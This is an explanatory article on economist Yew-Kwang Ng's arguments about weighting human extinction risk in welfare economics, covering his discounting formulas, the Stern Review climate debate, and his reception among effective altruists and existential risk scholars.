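# How Yew-Kwang Ng's arguments about human extinction were received by climate economists, effective altruists and existential risk scholars

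## Ng's 1991 argument about risks of human extinction

Yew-Kwang Ng, a Malaysian-Australian economist, has argued since 1991 that policy should give great weight to small changes in extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out in a given year or century. He reasons that extinction would remove the welfare of everyone who would have lived afterwards, so even a tiny probability of it can outweigh a large and certain gain today. Climate economists argued over closely related questions after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy for the British government. From about 2018, Ng's work drew interest from effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

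Ng, born in Japanese-occupied Malaya in 1942, took his doctorate at the University of Sydney and was a professor at Monash University in Melbourne from 1985 to 2012. His field is welfare economics, which judges policies by how well off they leave people. As a hedonistic utilitarian, he thinks the best policy is the one that produces the greatest sum of happiness, a position he defended in *Welfarism and utilitarianism* (1990). Unlike many economists, he also thinks one can measure welfare on a numerical scale and compare it between people. His 1976 paper with Murray Kemp showed that no reasonable rule for social choice can ignore how strongly people prefer one thing to another. His extinction argument depends on these positions because it adds up the welfare of people who live thousands of years apart.

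### Discounting for survival alone

Economists usually count a future benefit for less than a present benefit of the same size. The standard formula for how much less carries the name of the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, the annual rate at which one marks down future goods or income, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%. The term δ is the rate at which one marks down future welfare itself. With 2% growth, η = 1 and δ = 0.01%, r is 2.01%, so nearly all of the discounting reflects the expectation that future people will be richer.

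Economists have long disagreed about δ. One reason for making it positive is impatience, which Ramsey thought indefensible. Another is that humanity may die out before the benefit arrives. Ng accepts only the second, so in his work δ is an uncertainty discount rate. In *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, Ng (2002) wrote that impartiality counts the welfare of future generations equally with ours, but rational choice weights welfare by the probability that it will be realized. Since humanity can reach a given century only by surviving all the earlier ones, these weights shrink with time and work like discount factors. Ng does not think it unfair that people who might live a trillion to the power of a trillion centuries from now have almost no weight in the sum, since they have almost no chance of existing.

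In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious* (1991), Ng asked how a society should decide about nuclear power, genetic engineering and other undertakings that might affect its survival. He treated humanity as a single body that maximises its expected welfare, defined as the sum of welfare at each future time multiplied by the probability of surviving until then. The paper does not use the Ramsey equation, because Ng measured welfare rather than goods. He set aside conflicts between nations and held the welfare of animals constant.

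Suppose that the annual risk of extinction is always δ. (Ng wrote r for this rate; the δ of later papers avoids a clash with the Ramsey equation.) The probability of surviving to time t is then e^(−δt), and humanity's life expectancy is the average of all possible end dates, each weighted by its likelihood:

∫₀^∞ t · δe^(−δt) dt = 1/δ

An annual extinction risk of 0.1% therefore gives humanity a life expectancy of 1,000 years. Its half-life, the number of years it has a 50% chance of surviving, is shorter because a few very long futures raise the average. The probability of surviving x years, e^(−δx), equals 1/2 when x = ln 2/δ, or about 0.693/δ, which is 693 years in this example.

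Ng assumed a constant risk of extinction because he did not know how the risk would change over time, and he liked that this made the mathematics much easier. He considered two alternatives. Humanity might be in special danger for the next thousand years and fairly safe afterwards, or it might be fairly safe until the sun runs down. He found no strong reason for either. Nuclear war is a threat now, but something far more destructive may exist in a thousand years, and people may have moved to a younger star by the time the sun fails.

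Now let welfare start at W₀ and grow at a rate i, and let P₀ be the probability of being alive at the start. Expected welfare is

∫₀^∞ P₀e^(−δt) · W₀e^(it) dt = P₀W₀/(δ − i)

as long as δ is larger than i. If i is larger, each later year adds more to the sum than the year before, despite the falling chance of reaching it, and the total is infinite. (It is infinite when the two are equal as well.) This was no idle case. World population was growing at more than 1% a year when Ng wrote, and income per head was rising too. He thought that δ should be a very small fraction of 1%, perhaps about 0.01%, since a rate of 1% would mean a less than 37% chance of surviving the next century. On current trends, then, i was well above δ.

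### The paradox of an infinite future

If total future welfare were infinite, a generation that cared only partly about the future would have to treat any measure that might destroy it exactly as a perfectly moral generation would. Suppose the present generation would give up one unit of its own welfare only in return for at least N units of future welfare. Future welfare then has a weight of 1/N, which Ng called α. A perfectly moral generation has N = 1, and a more selfish one might have N = 100. Unless a generation gives the future no weight at all, any measure with even the slightest chance of destroying the future carries an infinite expected loss, because a hundredth of infinity is still infinity.

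Ng tried several ways to resolve the problem. In one, the present generation trades its welfare directly against the probability of destruction, accepting, for example, a 0.1% risk of ending the future in return for x units of welfare. This conflicts with the first trade-off. The present generation would sacrifice an infinite amount of expected future welfare for a finite gain, yet refuse to give up one unit of its own welfare for fewer than N units of future welfare. Both the present and the future would be better off if N and x were higher. A higher N favours the present, and a higher x benefits the future because the present would run the risk less readily. Even a small reduction in risk gives the future an infinite gain in expected welfare, which outweighs a large rise in N. The same improvement is possible from any finite N and x, so no such pair is a stable compromise.

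Another approach ranks present welfare strictly first and uses future welfare only to break ties. Ng thought this irrational because anyone with some concern for the future would accept a small enough sacrifice for a large enough benefit. Similarly, a starving man who would not sell his bowl of rice for trinkets would sell a minute fraction of a grain for them. Ng also rejected the argument that no finite loss to the future matters because infinity minus a finite amount is still infinity. He argued that each generation's welfare is finite, and that a measure that required little sacrifice and greatly helped the next three generations would clearly be worth taking.

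### Why Ng thought the total finite

Ng rejected the premise that expected welfare is infinite with an "emphatic 'no!'", mainly because there would not be enough matter. A population that grows at 1% a year multiplies by about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ in 20,000 years. By then human bodies alone would need more than all the mass within 20,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could have travelled at the speed of light. Doubling the time multiplies the reachable mass by eight but squares the factor by which the population has grown. Growth of 0.001% a year would also exhaust the reachable matter, but it would take longer.

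Welfare per person might still rise for ever. With brains as they are, Ng thought, it could not, because there is a limit to the bliss a brain can register. He took more seriously the possibility that people might redesign themselves, by genetic engineering or by means nobody can yet imagine, and become capable of perhaps a trillion times as much happiness. But consciousness needs matter in a complex arrangement. Once designers have exhausted the gains in efficiency, more happiness requires a bigger brain, and the argument about mass applies again. (Ng measured a society's welfare by the total, a choice he defended in *What should we do about future generations?* (1989), and noted that using the average would only strengthen the case for finiteness.)

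The reasoning holds if welfare can grow no faster than reachable mass. Welfare then grows at most with the cube of time, and the integral of t³e^(−δt) from zero to infinity is 6/δ⁴, which may be very large but is finite for any fixed δ above zero.

The distinction in the paper's title between being very cautious and extremely cautious depends on this result. By "extremely cautious", Ng meant refusing anything that might reduce humanity's chance of survival, however large the finite benefit. People should be this cautious if expected welfare is infinite. If it is finite, they need only be very cautious, which means that a large enough gain can justify a small enough risk. Ng also considered an intermediate case, in which future welfare is finite unless people transform themselves and infinite if they do. They should then be extremely cautious about everything except self-transformation, about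 which they should be very cautious because it offers an infinite gain as well as risking an infinite loss. He did not discuss what extreme caution would mean when every option carries some risk, as may be true of both building and not building nuclear power stations. Presumably it would mean choosing whatever gives the best chance of survival and ignoring everything else.

Ng's paper contains no worked trade-off, but its formula supplies one; the arithmetic that follows is not his. At δ = 0.01% and with constant welfare, the future is worth 1/0.0001 = 10,000 years of present welfare. A one-off extinction risk of 0.1% therefore costs ten years of it. To be worth that risk, a benefit confined to the next thirty years would have to raise everyone's welfare by a third for the whole period. A permanent benefit has a much easier time, since a rise of only 0.1% in welfare for ever would cover the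 cost. The answer also depends heavily on δ:

| Annual extinction risk (δ) | Life expectancy | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Cost of a one-off 0.1% risk, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.005% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 99% | 100 |

So the safer one thinks humanity is in general, the greater the expected loss from an additional risk. Growth in welfare also increases this loss. With i = 0.005% and Ng's own δ, the future is worth 20,000 years and the expected loss doubles.

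### Does the total stay finite?

The weak point in Ng's argument is the step from a mortal humanity to a finite expected welfare. He rejected as wrong the idea that human society is immortal and its future welfare infinite, because "we cannot be certain of our immortality". But an expectation averages over possibilities, so any positive probability of a future that goes on for ever at a decent level of welfare makes the average infinite. To conclude that expected welfare is finite, Ng would have to be certain that humanity is mortal, and he was not. The second law of thermodynamics guarantees an end if the universe is a closed system, but he conceded that nobody can say definitely whether it is.

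Assuming that δ is constant hides this problem, because it makes the probability of surviving for ever zero. Ng said in 2002 that some risk remains in every period, but humanity could still have a chance of surviving for ever if that risk falls fast enough. For example, an annual risk that starts at 0.01% and halves every 10,000 years never reaches zero, yet it leaves humanity with about a 24% chance of surviving for ever. Expected welfare is then infinite even if welfare never grows. Martin Weitzman's later "dismal theorem" in climate economics has a similar problem with infinite expectations.

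Ng returned to infinity in *Infinite utility and Van Liedekerke's impossibility* (1995), a reply to the philosopher Luc Van Liedekerke. He argued that expected utility stays finite in practice because the universe and the beings in it have finite lifespans, which repeats the 1991 premise without a new defence. The new material was theoretical and concerned how a utilitarian should compare infinite streams of welfare. Two attractive principles seem to conflict in such comparisons: that more welfare is better, and that it makes no difference when the welfare occurs. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, discuss a football team with infinitely many players, whose talents run …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Training improves each player by one unit. Every player is better, but the list of talents is the same as before, so someone who cares only about the list must call the training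 useless.

Ng's solution was to require neutrality only for a finite number of swaps. Exchanging the welfare of two periods changes nothing, but an infinite number of zero changes has no determinate sum, so a utilitarian need not be indifferent to infinitely many swaps. Lauwers and Vallentyne cite this reply among the works that pointed out the conflict, and *Sacrificing the Patrol* (Van Liedekerke and Lauwers 1997) includes it in its references, but not the 1991 paper. The reply helps to show that some infinite futures can be better than others, but it doesn't make extinction any less bad, since an endless good future is still infinitely better than a finite one.

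Published replies to Ng's 1991 finiteness argument are hard to find. The closest thing is a parallel discussion in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed that a positive probability of an infinite world breaks the usual comparison of expected values. Bostrom's main worry, the opposite of Ng's, was that if the cosmos already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, nothing we do changes the totals and every act comes out equally good. But some of the repairs he examined let any scenario with infinite stakes, however improbable, outweigh all the finite ones. Bostrom called this the problem of fanaticism, and extreme caution in Ng's sense looks like an instance of it. He also argued that a person choosing for himself may decline to value an eternity in heaven infinitely, but someone who thinks that the value of a world is the sum of its parts, as Ng is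 committed to thinking, cannot avoid infinite values this way. Bostrom's 47 references do not include Ng, although they include a paper by James Cain from the same 1995 journal issue as Ng's reply, and both Ng in 1991 and Bostrom thanked John Broome for comments.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's more recent *Longtermism in an Infinite World* considers ways to extend the sum of welfare to infinite cases. Some of these let people reason as if only the finite part of the world that they can affect existed. This works well when the infinite part consists of strangers in distant galaxies, but it helps much less with Ng's problem, where the infinite part is humanity's own future, which extinction would remove.

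The gap weakens Ng's reassurance more than his warning. A reader who accepts only the finite futures already has reason to make large sacrifices for small reductions in extinction risk, and adding a chance of an endless future cannot weaken that reason. But Ng has not justified stopping at "very cautious", which would require giving endless survival a probability of exactly zero or having a principled reason to leave it out.

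## The climate economics debate after the Stern Review

The Stern Review called for immediate and strong action to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Most of the damage these cuts would prevent is decades or centuries away, so the case for them depends heavily on the consumption discount rate, and Stern's rate was low. The American economists William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman reviewed the report in 2007 and preferred much higher rates. Ng (2010) compared the three positions using the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, which appeared in print in *Climatic Change* in 2011. The last column below, which is not Ng's, gives the most that anyone should pay today to prevent a million dollars of damage in 200 years.

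| | δ | η | g | r | Present value of $1 million in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $15,700 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $22 |
| Weitzman | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $9 |

Ng sided with Stern's critics on r. Happiness studies find that extra income adds little to the happiness of people who are already moderately well off, which suggests that η is well above Stern's value of 1. Weitzman thought even η = 3 reasonable, which gives r = 6% with 2% growth and δ = 0. Ng put r at 5–6% and accepted that, at that rate, strong immediate action is a poor investment if the only question is how to spread consumption over time. He doubted that 2% growth could last for thousands of years, but discounting at these rates leaves so little value after two centuries that the later growth rate hardly matters.

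Ng thought even Stern's figure for δ was far too high. Stern included 0.1% a year for the possibility of extinction, which implies a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Ng called this "VERY excessive" and put δ below 0.01%. He pointed out that asteroids a kilometre or more across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and that the average vertebrate species lasts two to four million years. These figures are evidence about natural risks, not man-made ones such as climate change. Ng granted that modern technology might have raised the risk, but he thought people would probably deal with global warming, if imperfectly, unless they insisted on business as usual.

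### Marginal and total utility

Ng's main objection was that Stern and his critics both compared the marginal utility of a dollar of consumption now with that of a dollar of consumption later. If climate change might cause extinction, people today give up some marginal utility to reduce the risk, while the future could lose its total utility, meaning all the welfare in all the lives that would have followed.

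Ng illustrated this with growth rates. If incomes grow 2% a year, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as people today. If vigorous climate policy reduces growth to 1.8%, they will be about six times as rich. He asked whether they would want the extra income if it came with a significant chance of never being born.

Happiness studies support both halves of the comparison. Extra consumption adds little to happiness, so the sacrifice is small, while people in most countries rate their happiness at 7 or more out of 10, so the loss of a life is large. The first finding pushes up r, which weakens Stern's argument, but it strengthens Ng's. The surveys do not show where on the scale a life stops being worth living, and Ng had to assume that 7 is far above that point. He also expected brain stimulation and genetic engineering to make future people much happier, which would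 make the loss of their lives even greater.

### Risks that policy can and cannot change

A higher extinction risk normally makes the future count for less. One of Ng's reviewers pointed out the odd implication that a low-lying island state that expects the sea to cover it should discount the future heavily and so do less about climate change. Ng replied that this treats the risk, δ, as fixed, when the purpose of mitigation is to lower it. He gave the example of a house in an area prone to bush fires, where a greater danger of fire is a reason to clear the ground around the house, even though it makes redecorating less worthwhile. In the same way, a risk of celestial collision that nobody can affect should reduce our willingness to sacrifice for the future, while a risk from warming should increase it.

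In *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (*Global Policy*, 2016), Ng reported the unexpected result that a higher probability of extinction may either increase or decrease our willingness to reduce it, and gave conditions for each. In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare* (2018), he explained that a higher probability leaves more risk to remove but also makes it less likely that anyone will survive to enjoy the benefit.

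A small calculation, not Ng's, shows how this works. Suppose that the background risk is 0.01% a year, that warming adds a further risk, and that a policy can halve the added risk for ever. With constant welfare, the future is worth 1/δ years of present welfare. If warming adds 0.001% a year, the policy is worth about 430 years of present welfare. If it adds 0.01%, the policy is worth about 1,670 years, but if it adds 0.1%, the value falls to about 760, because even the halved risk will probably end humanity fairly soon. A policy that removed all of the added risk would always be worth more the larger that risk was, so the bush-fire intuition holds in that case. It can fail when a policy leaves much of a severe risk in place.

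### The simulation

Ng's 2010 article compares three policies in a numerical example. Case 1 is business as usual. Case 2 cuts emissions, which slows growth in this century and speeds it up in the next, but does not affect extinction risk. Case 3 cuts emissions further and also lowers that risk. Utility is u = 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption per head relative to today's (η = 2). A separate factor, for population growth and better technology, raises welfare by 1% a year in the first century, 0.1% in the second and 0.01% after that.

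| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption growth, years 0–100 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Consumption growth, years 100–200 | 1% | 1.52% | 1.6% |
| Annual extinction risk, years 0–100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Annual extinction risk, years 100–200 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Annual extinction risk after year 200 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Expected welfare, years 0–100 | 107.88 | 92.50 | 88.80 |
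| Expected welfare, years 100–200 | 94.77 | 91.80 | 91.43 |
| Expected welfare after year 200 | 3,208.87 | 3,211.33 | 4,834.04 |
| Total | 3,411.52 | 3,395.63 | 5,014.27 |

Case 2 does slightly worse than business as usual, as Nordhaus would expect. Case 3 does 47% better, although it costs more than Case 2 in each of the first two centuries. All of the net gain comes from permanently cutting the annual risk from 0.04% to 0.03% after year 200. Cases 1 and 3 have the same consumption by then, so without that cut their later welfare would be equal and Case 3 would total about 3,389, the lowest of the three. The lower risk in the second century adds only about half a unit.

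In a second run, Ng raised the extra growth in welfare to 1.5%, 0.15% and 0.02% for the three periods. His printed totals are 3,458.45, 3,316.75 and 9,860.98, which make Case 3 nearly three times as good as Case 1. These totals are wrong because Cases 1 and 2 have the same values for the years after 200 as in the first run, although faster growth in welfare should have raised them. A recalculation from the formulas in Ng's appendix, made for this reference and not a published correction, gives 4,834.04 and 4,837.33 for those years. The totals are then about 5,084, 5,063 and 9,971, so Case 3 is about twice as good as Case 1. Ng's qualitative point still holds because the advantage of Case 3 still triples from the first run to the second.

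The same formulas reset time to zero at years 100 and 200, so they omit the welfare growth and extinction risk accumulated by then. Including both in the first run roughly triples the totals, to about 9,600 for Cases 1 and 2 and 14,400 for Case 3, but the ranking stays the same, with Case 3 about 50% higher than Case 1.

The size of the risks is a more serious problem. Ng had just argued that δ should be below 0.01%, yet his simulation uses 0.03–0.04% for nearly the whole future. The policy in Case 3 lowers the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points, as much as the entire extinction risk he considered plausible. If he had used 0.01% after year 200, welfare would have grown as fast as the chance of survival fell, and the total would have been infinite, which is the problem he had tried to resolve in 1991. Ng offered the example only to illustrate how a permanent cut in risk can outweigh two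 centuries of lower consumption. It gives no reason to think that climate policy would reduce risk by this much.

### Ng's answer to the dismal theorem

Weitzman shared Ng's view that catastrophe mattered more than the ordinary costs of warming, and wrote in his 2007 review that economists lacked a usable framework for extreme disasters. In 2009 he published what he called the dismal theorem. It applies when the probability of ever worse climate outcomes falls only slowly, and an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of a dollar carried into the future can then be infinite, in which case people today should be willing to give up all their consumption to secure that dollar.

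Ng's 1991 conclusion of "extreme caution" was similar, but it applied only if expected welfare was infinite, which he denied. In 2010 he added that people who gave up all their consumption would die, leaving no future generations to benefit. In his 2018 lecture he argued that if total utility is finite, no marginal utility can be infinite. He also said that utility cannot be infinitely negative, because our capacity for suffering is finite and suicide is an option.

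The argument needs a small correction, because a bounded utility function can still have an infinitely steep slope at a single point, as the square root of consumption does at zero. But under a bounded function, no finite amount of consumption can be infinitely valuable to one person, and this is enough to block Weitzman's conclusion for a population of fixed size and lifespan. Requiring utility to be bounded also rules out the function in Ng's own simulation, 1 − 1/c, which falls without limit as consumption (c) approaches zero. The simulation avoids the problem only because consumption never falls in it.

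### What other economists did with the question

Few economists seem to have taken up either article. One exception is *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a 2025 book chapter by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, which Alexandrie skimmed and thought correct, the chapter lists Ng's 2016 article, Jason Matheny's work on asteroids, and Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's work on pandemics as examples of cost-effectiveness analyses that rely on the enormous loss of future generations. Alexandrie and Eden dispute that argument on demographic grounds and do not single out what Ng wrote about climate.

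The closest parallel to Ng's analysis is a working paper by Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*. It starts from nearly the same idea, that the most relevant trade-off may be between present consumption and the mere existence of future generations. They used the climate-economy model RESPONSE to compare business as usual with emission paths that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. Extinction risk in the model is Stern's 0.1% a year plus an amount b for each degree of warming above 1°C. They tried values of b from zero to one percentage point, and varied both η and the weight given to a larger total population. Because small differences in annual risk take a long time to add up, they ran the model for at least 10,000 years. A shorter run can wrongly favour business as usual, as Ng had also warned.

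In the simplest comparison, they left out ordinary climate damage, took the total view (which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare) and set η at 2. Business as usual ranked above the 3°C path only when b was exactly zero. The smallest positive value they tried, 0.00001 percentage points per degree, reversed the result. With ordinary damage included, the 3°C path ranked higher even when b was zero. In their main results, the 2°C path was best whenever b was at least 0.01 percentage points, whatever the ethical parameters. Business as usual did better in a few cases with a very small b, a high η and a measure that averages welfare across people instead of adding it up.

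Méjean and colleagues concluded that the best policy depends more on extinction risk than on ordinary damage. This supports Ng's claim about the structure of the problem, but the result depends on an assumed link between temperature and extinction, and they conceded that even the baseline of 0.1% has little if any empirical basis. They also found a case of the reversal Ng described in 2016: if extinction risk rises by more than 50 percentage points per degree of warming, cutting emissions is no longer worthwhile because hardly anyone will be alive to benefit.

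Méjean and colleagues cite none of Ng's articles on extinction. They do cite his 1989 paper on population ethics, as the source of "number-dampened" utilitarianism, in which extra people add value at a diminishing rate. Their study was published in 2020 as *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* in *Climatic Change*, the journal that had published Ng's simulation nine years earlier. Ng had also overlooked earlier work. He wrote in 2010 that, to his knowledge, no analyst had let the extinction risk depend on environmental policy. But Méjean and colleagues cite models going back to Maureen Cropper's of 1976 in which pollution can trigger an irreversible collapse of welfare to zero, and they interpret this collapse as extinction.

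The neglect of Ng's work continued in Australia, his own country. In May 2026 the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh said economists had largely neglected the topic. His welfare formula multiplies utility at each date by a term that drops to zero at extinction, and he argued that discount rates of 3–5% are better suited to streams of income than to the survival of future generations. Both points are close to Ng's, but the lecture's references include Weitzman's 2009 paper and nothing by Ng.

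### How likely is extinction from climate change?

Ng's argument depends on the probability that warming will cause extinction, which he never estimated. In 2010 he compared the situation to boarding a plane with a 1% chance of a bomb on it, but the 1% was illustrative. In 2018 he cited melting ice, forest fires and methane release as processes that could speed up warming, and heat stress as a threat to survival over large areas. He thought imminent extinction "very unlikely" but said that even a 0.005% probability of excessive warming, and the extinction risk that came with it, was unacceptable. The probability of excessive warming is different from the probability of extinction. Climate scientists estimate how much the planet will warm for a given amount of carbon dioxide, but estimating whether that warming would kill everyone takes further evidence about food, disease, war and adaptation.

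Scientific assessments had not supplied that evidence by 2023. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp (2023) found no comprehensive study of whether ecological collapse could end humanity, and noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does not address the question directly. He did not find this gap reassuring, because more than 60% of IPCC authors in one survey expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than a tenth of the temperature mentions in IPCC reports concerned warming that high. Kemp also thought the main danger might come from climate change setting off or worsening other crises, an effect that researchers have barely begun to model.

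The available estimates are personal judgements and differ greatly. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Halstead examined the question in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023), and *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives his best guess for the indirect risk as about 1 in 100,000. Both figures cover existential risk, which includes more than extinction. Kemp found Ord's assessment unconvincing, partly because Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential without specifying what that potential is. The case studies in Leigh's 2026 lecture were artificial intelligence and bioterrorism, and Leigh remarked that with many environmental harms, even late action can still secure survival.

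The difference between Ord's figure and Halstead's is large enough to decide whether Ng's argument works. In Ng's example, society cuts growth from 2% to 1.8% for a century. With the utility function from his simulation, a constant population and δ = 0.01%, this sacrifice loses about three years of a rich society's welfare, and the future is worth about 10,000 such years. (This calculation, too, is not Ng's, and it ignores any loss of income after the century ends.) The sacrifice is therefore worth making if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.03 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,200. If it eliminated a risk of 1 in 1,000, the gain in expected welfare would be about three times the loss, but for a risk of 1 in 100,000 the gain would be only about a thirtieth of the loss, or a third if δ were as low as 0.001%.

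At Stern's discount rate, the ordinary damage from warming is enough to justify cutting emissions, so his case does not depend on these guesses about extinction risk. Ng had accepted a higher rate, at which that damage is not enough, so his case holds only if the risk is closer to Ord's figure than to Halstead's.

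## Recognition by effective altruists and existential risk scholars

Existential risk scholars had more reason than climate economists to notice Ng. They study risks of extinction and of any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and many share his view that extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent future lives. Yet the papers in which Nick Bostrom set out the subject do not cite Ng.

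### The citation record

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined the term and surveyed the dangers. None of its 104 references is to Ng, although they include a welfare economics textbook and two papers on discounting. On extinction, Bostrom relied more on the philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* (1996) he called excellent. He ended with "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster. This is close to what Ng had called extreme caution, but Bostrom offered it as a way to help set priorities and allowed that other moral aims count too.

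Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from the utilitarian premises that Ng holds, is a closer parallel. Bostrom estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, he concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than settling the supercluster sooner, and that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

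On Ng's 1991 formula, with an annual extinction risk of 0.01%, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing only 100 years of present welfare. Bostrom's figure is larger mostly because Ng assumed that the annual risk would never fall, while Bostrom in effect assumed that a civilisation spread across the supercluster would last as long as its stars. Bostrom's total is finite, but a utilitarian who accepts it will be almost as cautious as one who thinks the future is infinitely valuable. None of the fifteen footnotes in Bostrom's paper mentions Ng, though one touches on his problem by noting that utilitarians may have trouble refusing to discount the future if their actions could affect infinitely many people. Bostrom set that possibility aside.

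Bostrom's 2011 draft of the paper he published in 2013 as *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* cites Derek Parfit and Leslie but again not Ng. Bostrom thanked Seth Baum, a scholar of global catastrophic risk who knew of Ng's article, for comments. In *Bibliography*, Baum (2011) listed 115 works on catastrophes that could seriously harm or end civilisation, partly to answer the complaint that little had been written about them. Ng's 1991 paper is one of only seven entries from 1991 or earlier. Baum did not comment on it, so the list shows that he had found the paper but not that he had used it.

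Matheny's approach in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) was closer to Ng's. He treated the value of preventing extinction as the value of all future human lives, and estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts. Ng cited the paper in 2018.

### Oxford and 80,000 Hours in 2018

On 22 February 2018 Ng gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at Oxford, hosted by the university's economics department and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre associated with effective altruism. He joined the institute's advisory board that year and left it in 2023. The lecture was published as a working paper in September 2018 and in *Global Policy* in 2019. Ng proposed that effective altruists give first priority to reducing the risk of extinction and second priority to reducing animal suffering. To show how much would be lost through extinction,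 he quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives and Bostrom's of 10¹⁶. He also praised a draft of Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

By then Ng had taken up ideas from the newer literature. In 1991 he had seen no strong reason to think that humanity was in a period of special danger, but in 2018 he cited Bostrom for the view that the next century or two would be a critical phase, and Matheny for the view that settling space would make extinction much less likely afterwards. This changes the 1991 model substantially, because a short period of danger followed by safety leaves a much longer expected future than the same danger continuing forever.

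Ng also answered an argument that the risk of extinction must be high now. The galaxy has billions of stars, yet no other civilisation has visited us, which may mean that most civilisations die out soon after reaching our stage. Ng replied that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so few civilisations could have reached us within the lifespan of our species. This reply is weak because the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, and a civilisation that arose a hundred million years ago would have had ample time to arrive before humans existed. Ng added that aliens may already have visited in ancient times, which would leave no absence to explain, but he relied on studies he did not name.

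About a week after the lecture, Ng recorded an interview for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Wiblin and Harris (2018) published it as *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*. In his introduction, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, said that Ng, working "totally independently" in Singapore, had developed and published many of effective altruism's main ideas years before the movement did. Ng was in fact at Monash in 1991, when he made the extinction argument, and moved to Singapore only in 2013. In the interview itself, Wiblin claimed more narrowly that by the 1990s Ng had reached the movement's main topics of poverty, animal welfare and preventing the end of civilisation. He asked whether anyone who thought seriously about maximising welfare would arrive at the same list, and Ng agreed, at least to some extent.

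The reading list that accompanies the interview puts the 1991 paper under the heading "Why we should be extremely cautious about existential risks", although Ng had rejected that conclusion in favour of being "very cautious". Wiblin did raise this difference in the interview when he asked why the argument doesn't require us to spend almost everything on preventing extinction. Ng repeated his replies to Weitzman's dismal theorem. He favoured spending "a lot" on environmental protection, but perhaps not most of what we have.

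He also said that lowering the probability of extinction by even 0.0001% would have a huge effect on welfare. Under his 1991 formula, with constant welfare and an annual extinction risk of 0.01%, such a reduction is worth about four days of the whole world's present welfare. That is a lot for a one-in-a-million change, but small enough that other aims could be worth as much.

Ng told Wiblin that others had not appreciated his work on extinction enough. After his 2016 article appeared, in early 2018 by his guess, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, emailed to congratulate him and invite him to a conference, which he thought too far away to attend. He knew of no economist who had tried to rebut him and supposed that most had not paid the question enough attention. This fits the climate literature, where most work did not respond to Ng, though the lack of response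 is poor evidence of agreement.

The entry *Yew-Kwang Ng* in the wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describes him as "a figure of central importance in the history of effective altruism". It bases this on his work as a whole, from welfare biology (the study of which animals can suffer and how to help them) to population ethics, and the ethics of existential risk is only one of the topics it lists. Ng himself told Wiblin that his 1995 paper on welfare biology was probably more important than all his refereed economics papers combined.

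### How early was Ng?

Ng was early, but several well-known writers made his central point in the decade before his paper, most of them while thinking about nuclear war. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell argued that extinction would cancel all future generations. He thought we had no right to treat even a small risk of extinction like an ordinary risk, because the stake is infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. Ng's paper starts from this paradox.

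Sagan did the arithmetic a year later, in a *Foreign Affairs* article on nuclear winter. He assumed that about five billion people would be alive at any time, that each would live a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, like other successful species. On those assumptions, 500 trillion people are still to come, so a war that caused extinction would be about a million times worse than one that killed hundreds of millions.

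Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth would stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He believed most people held the opposite view.

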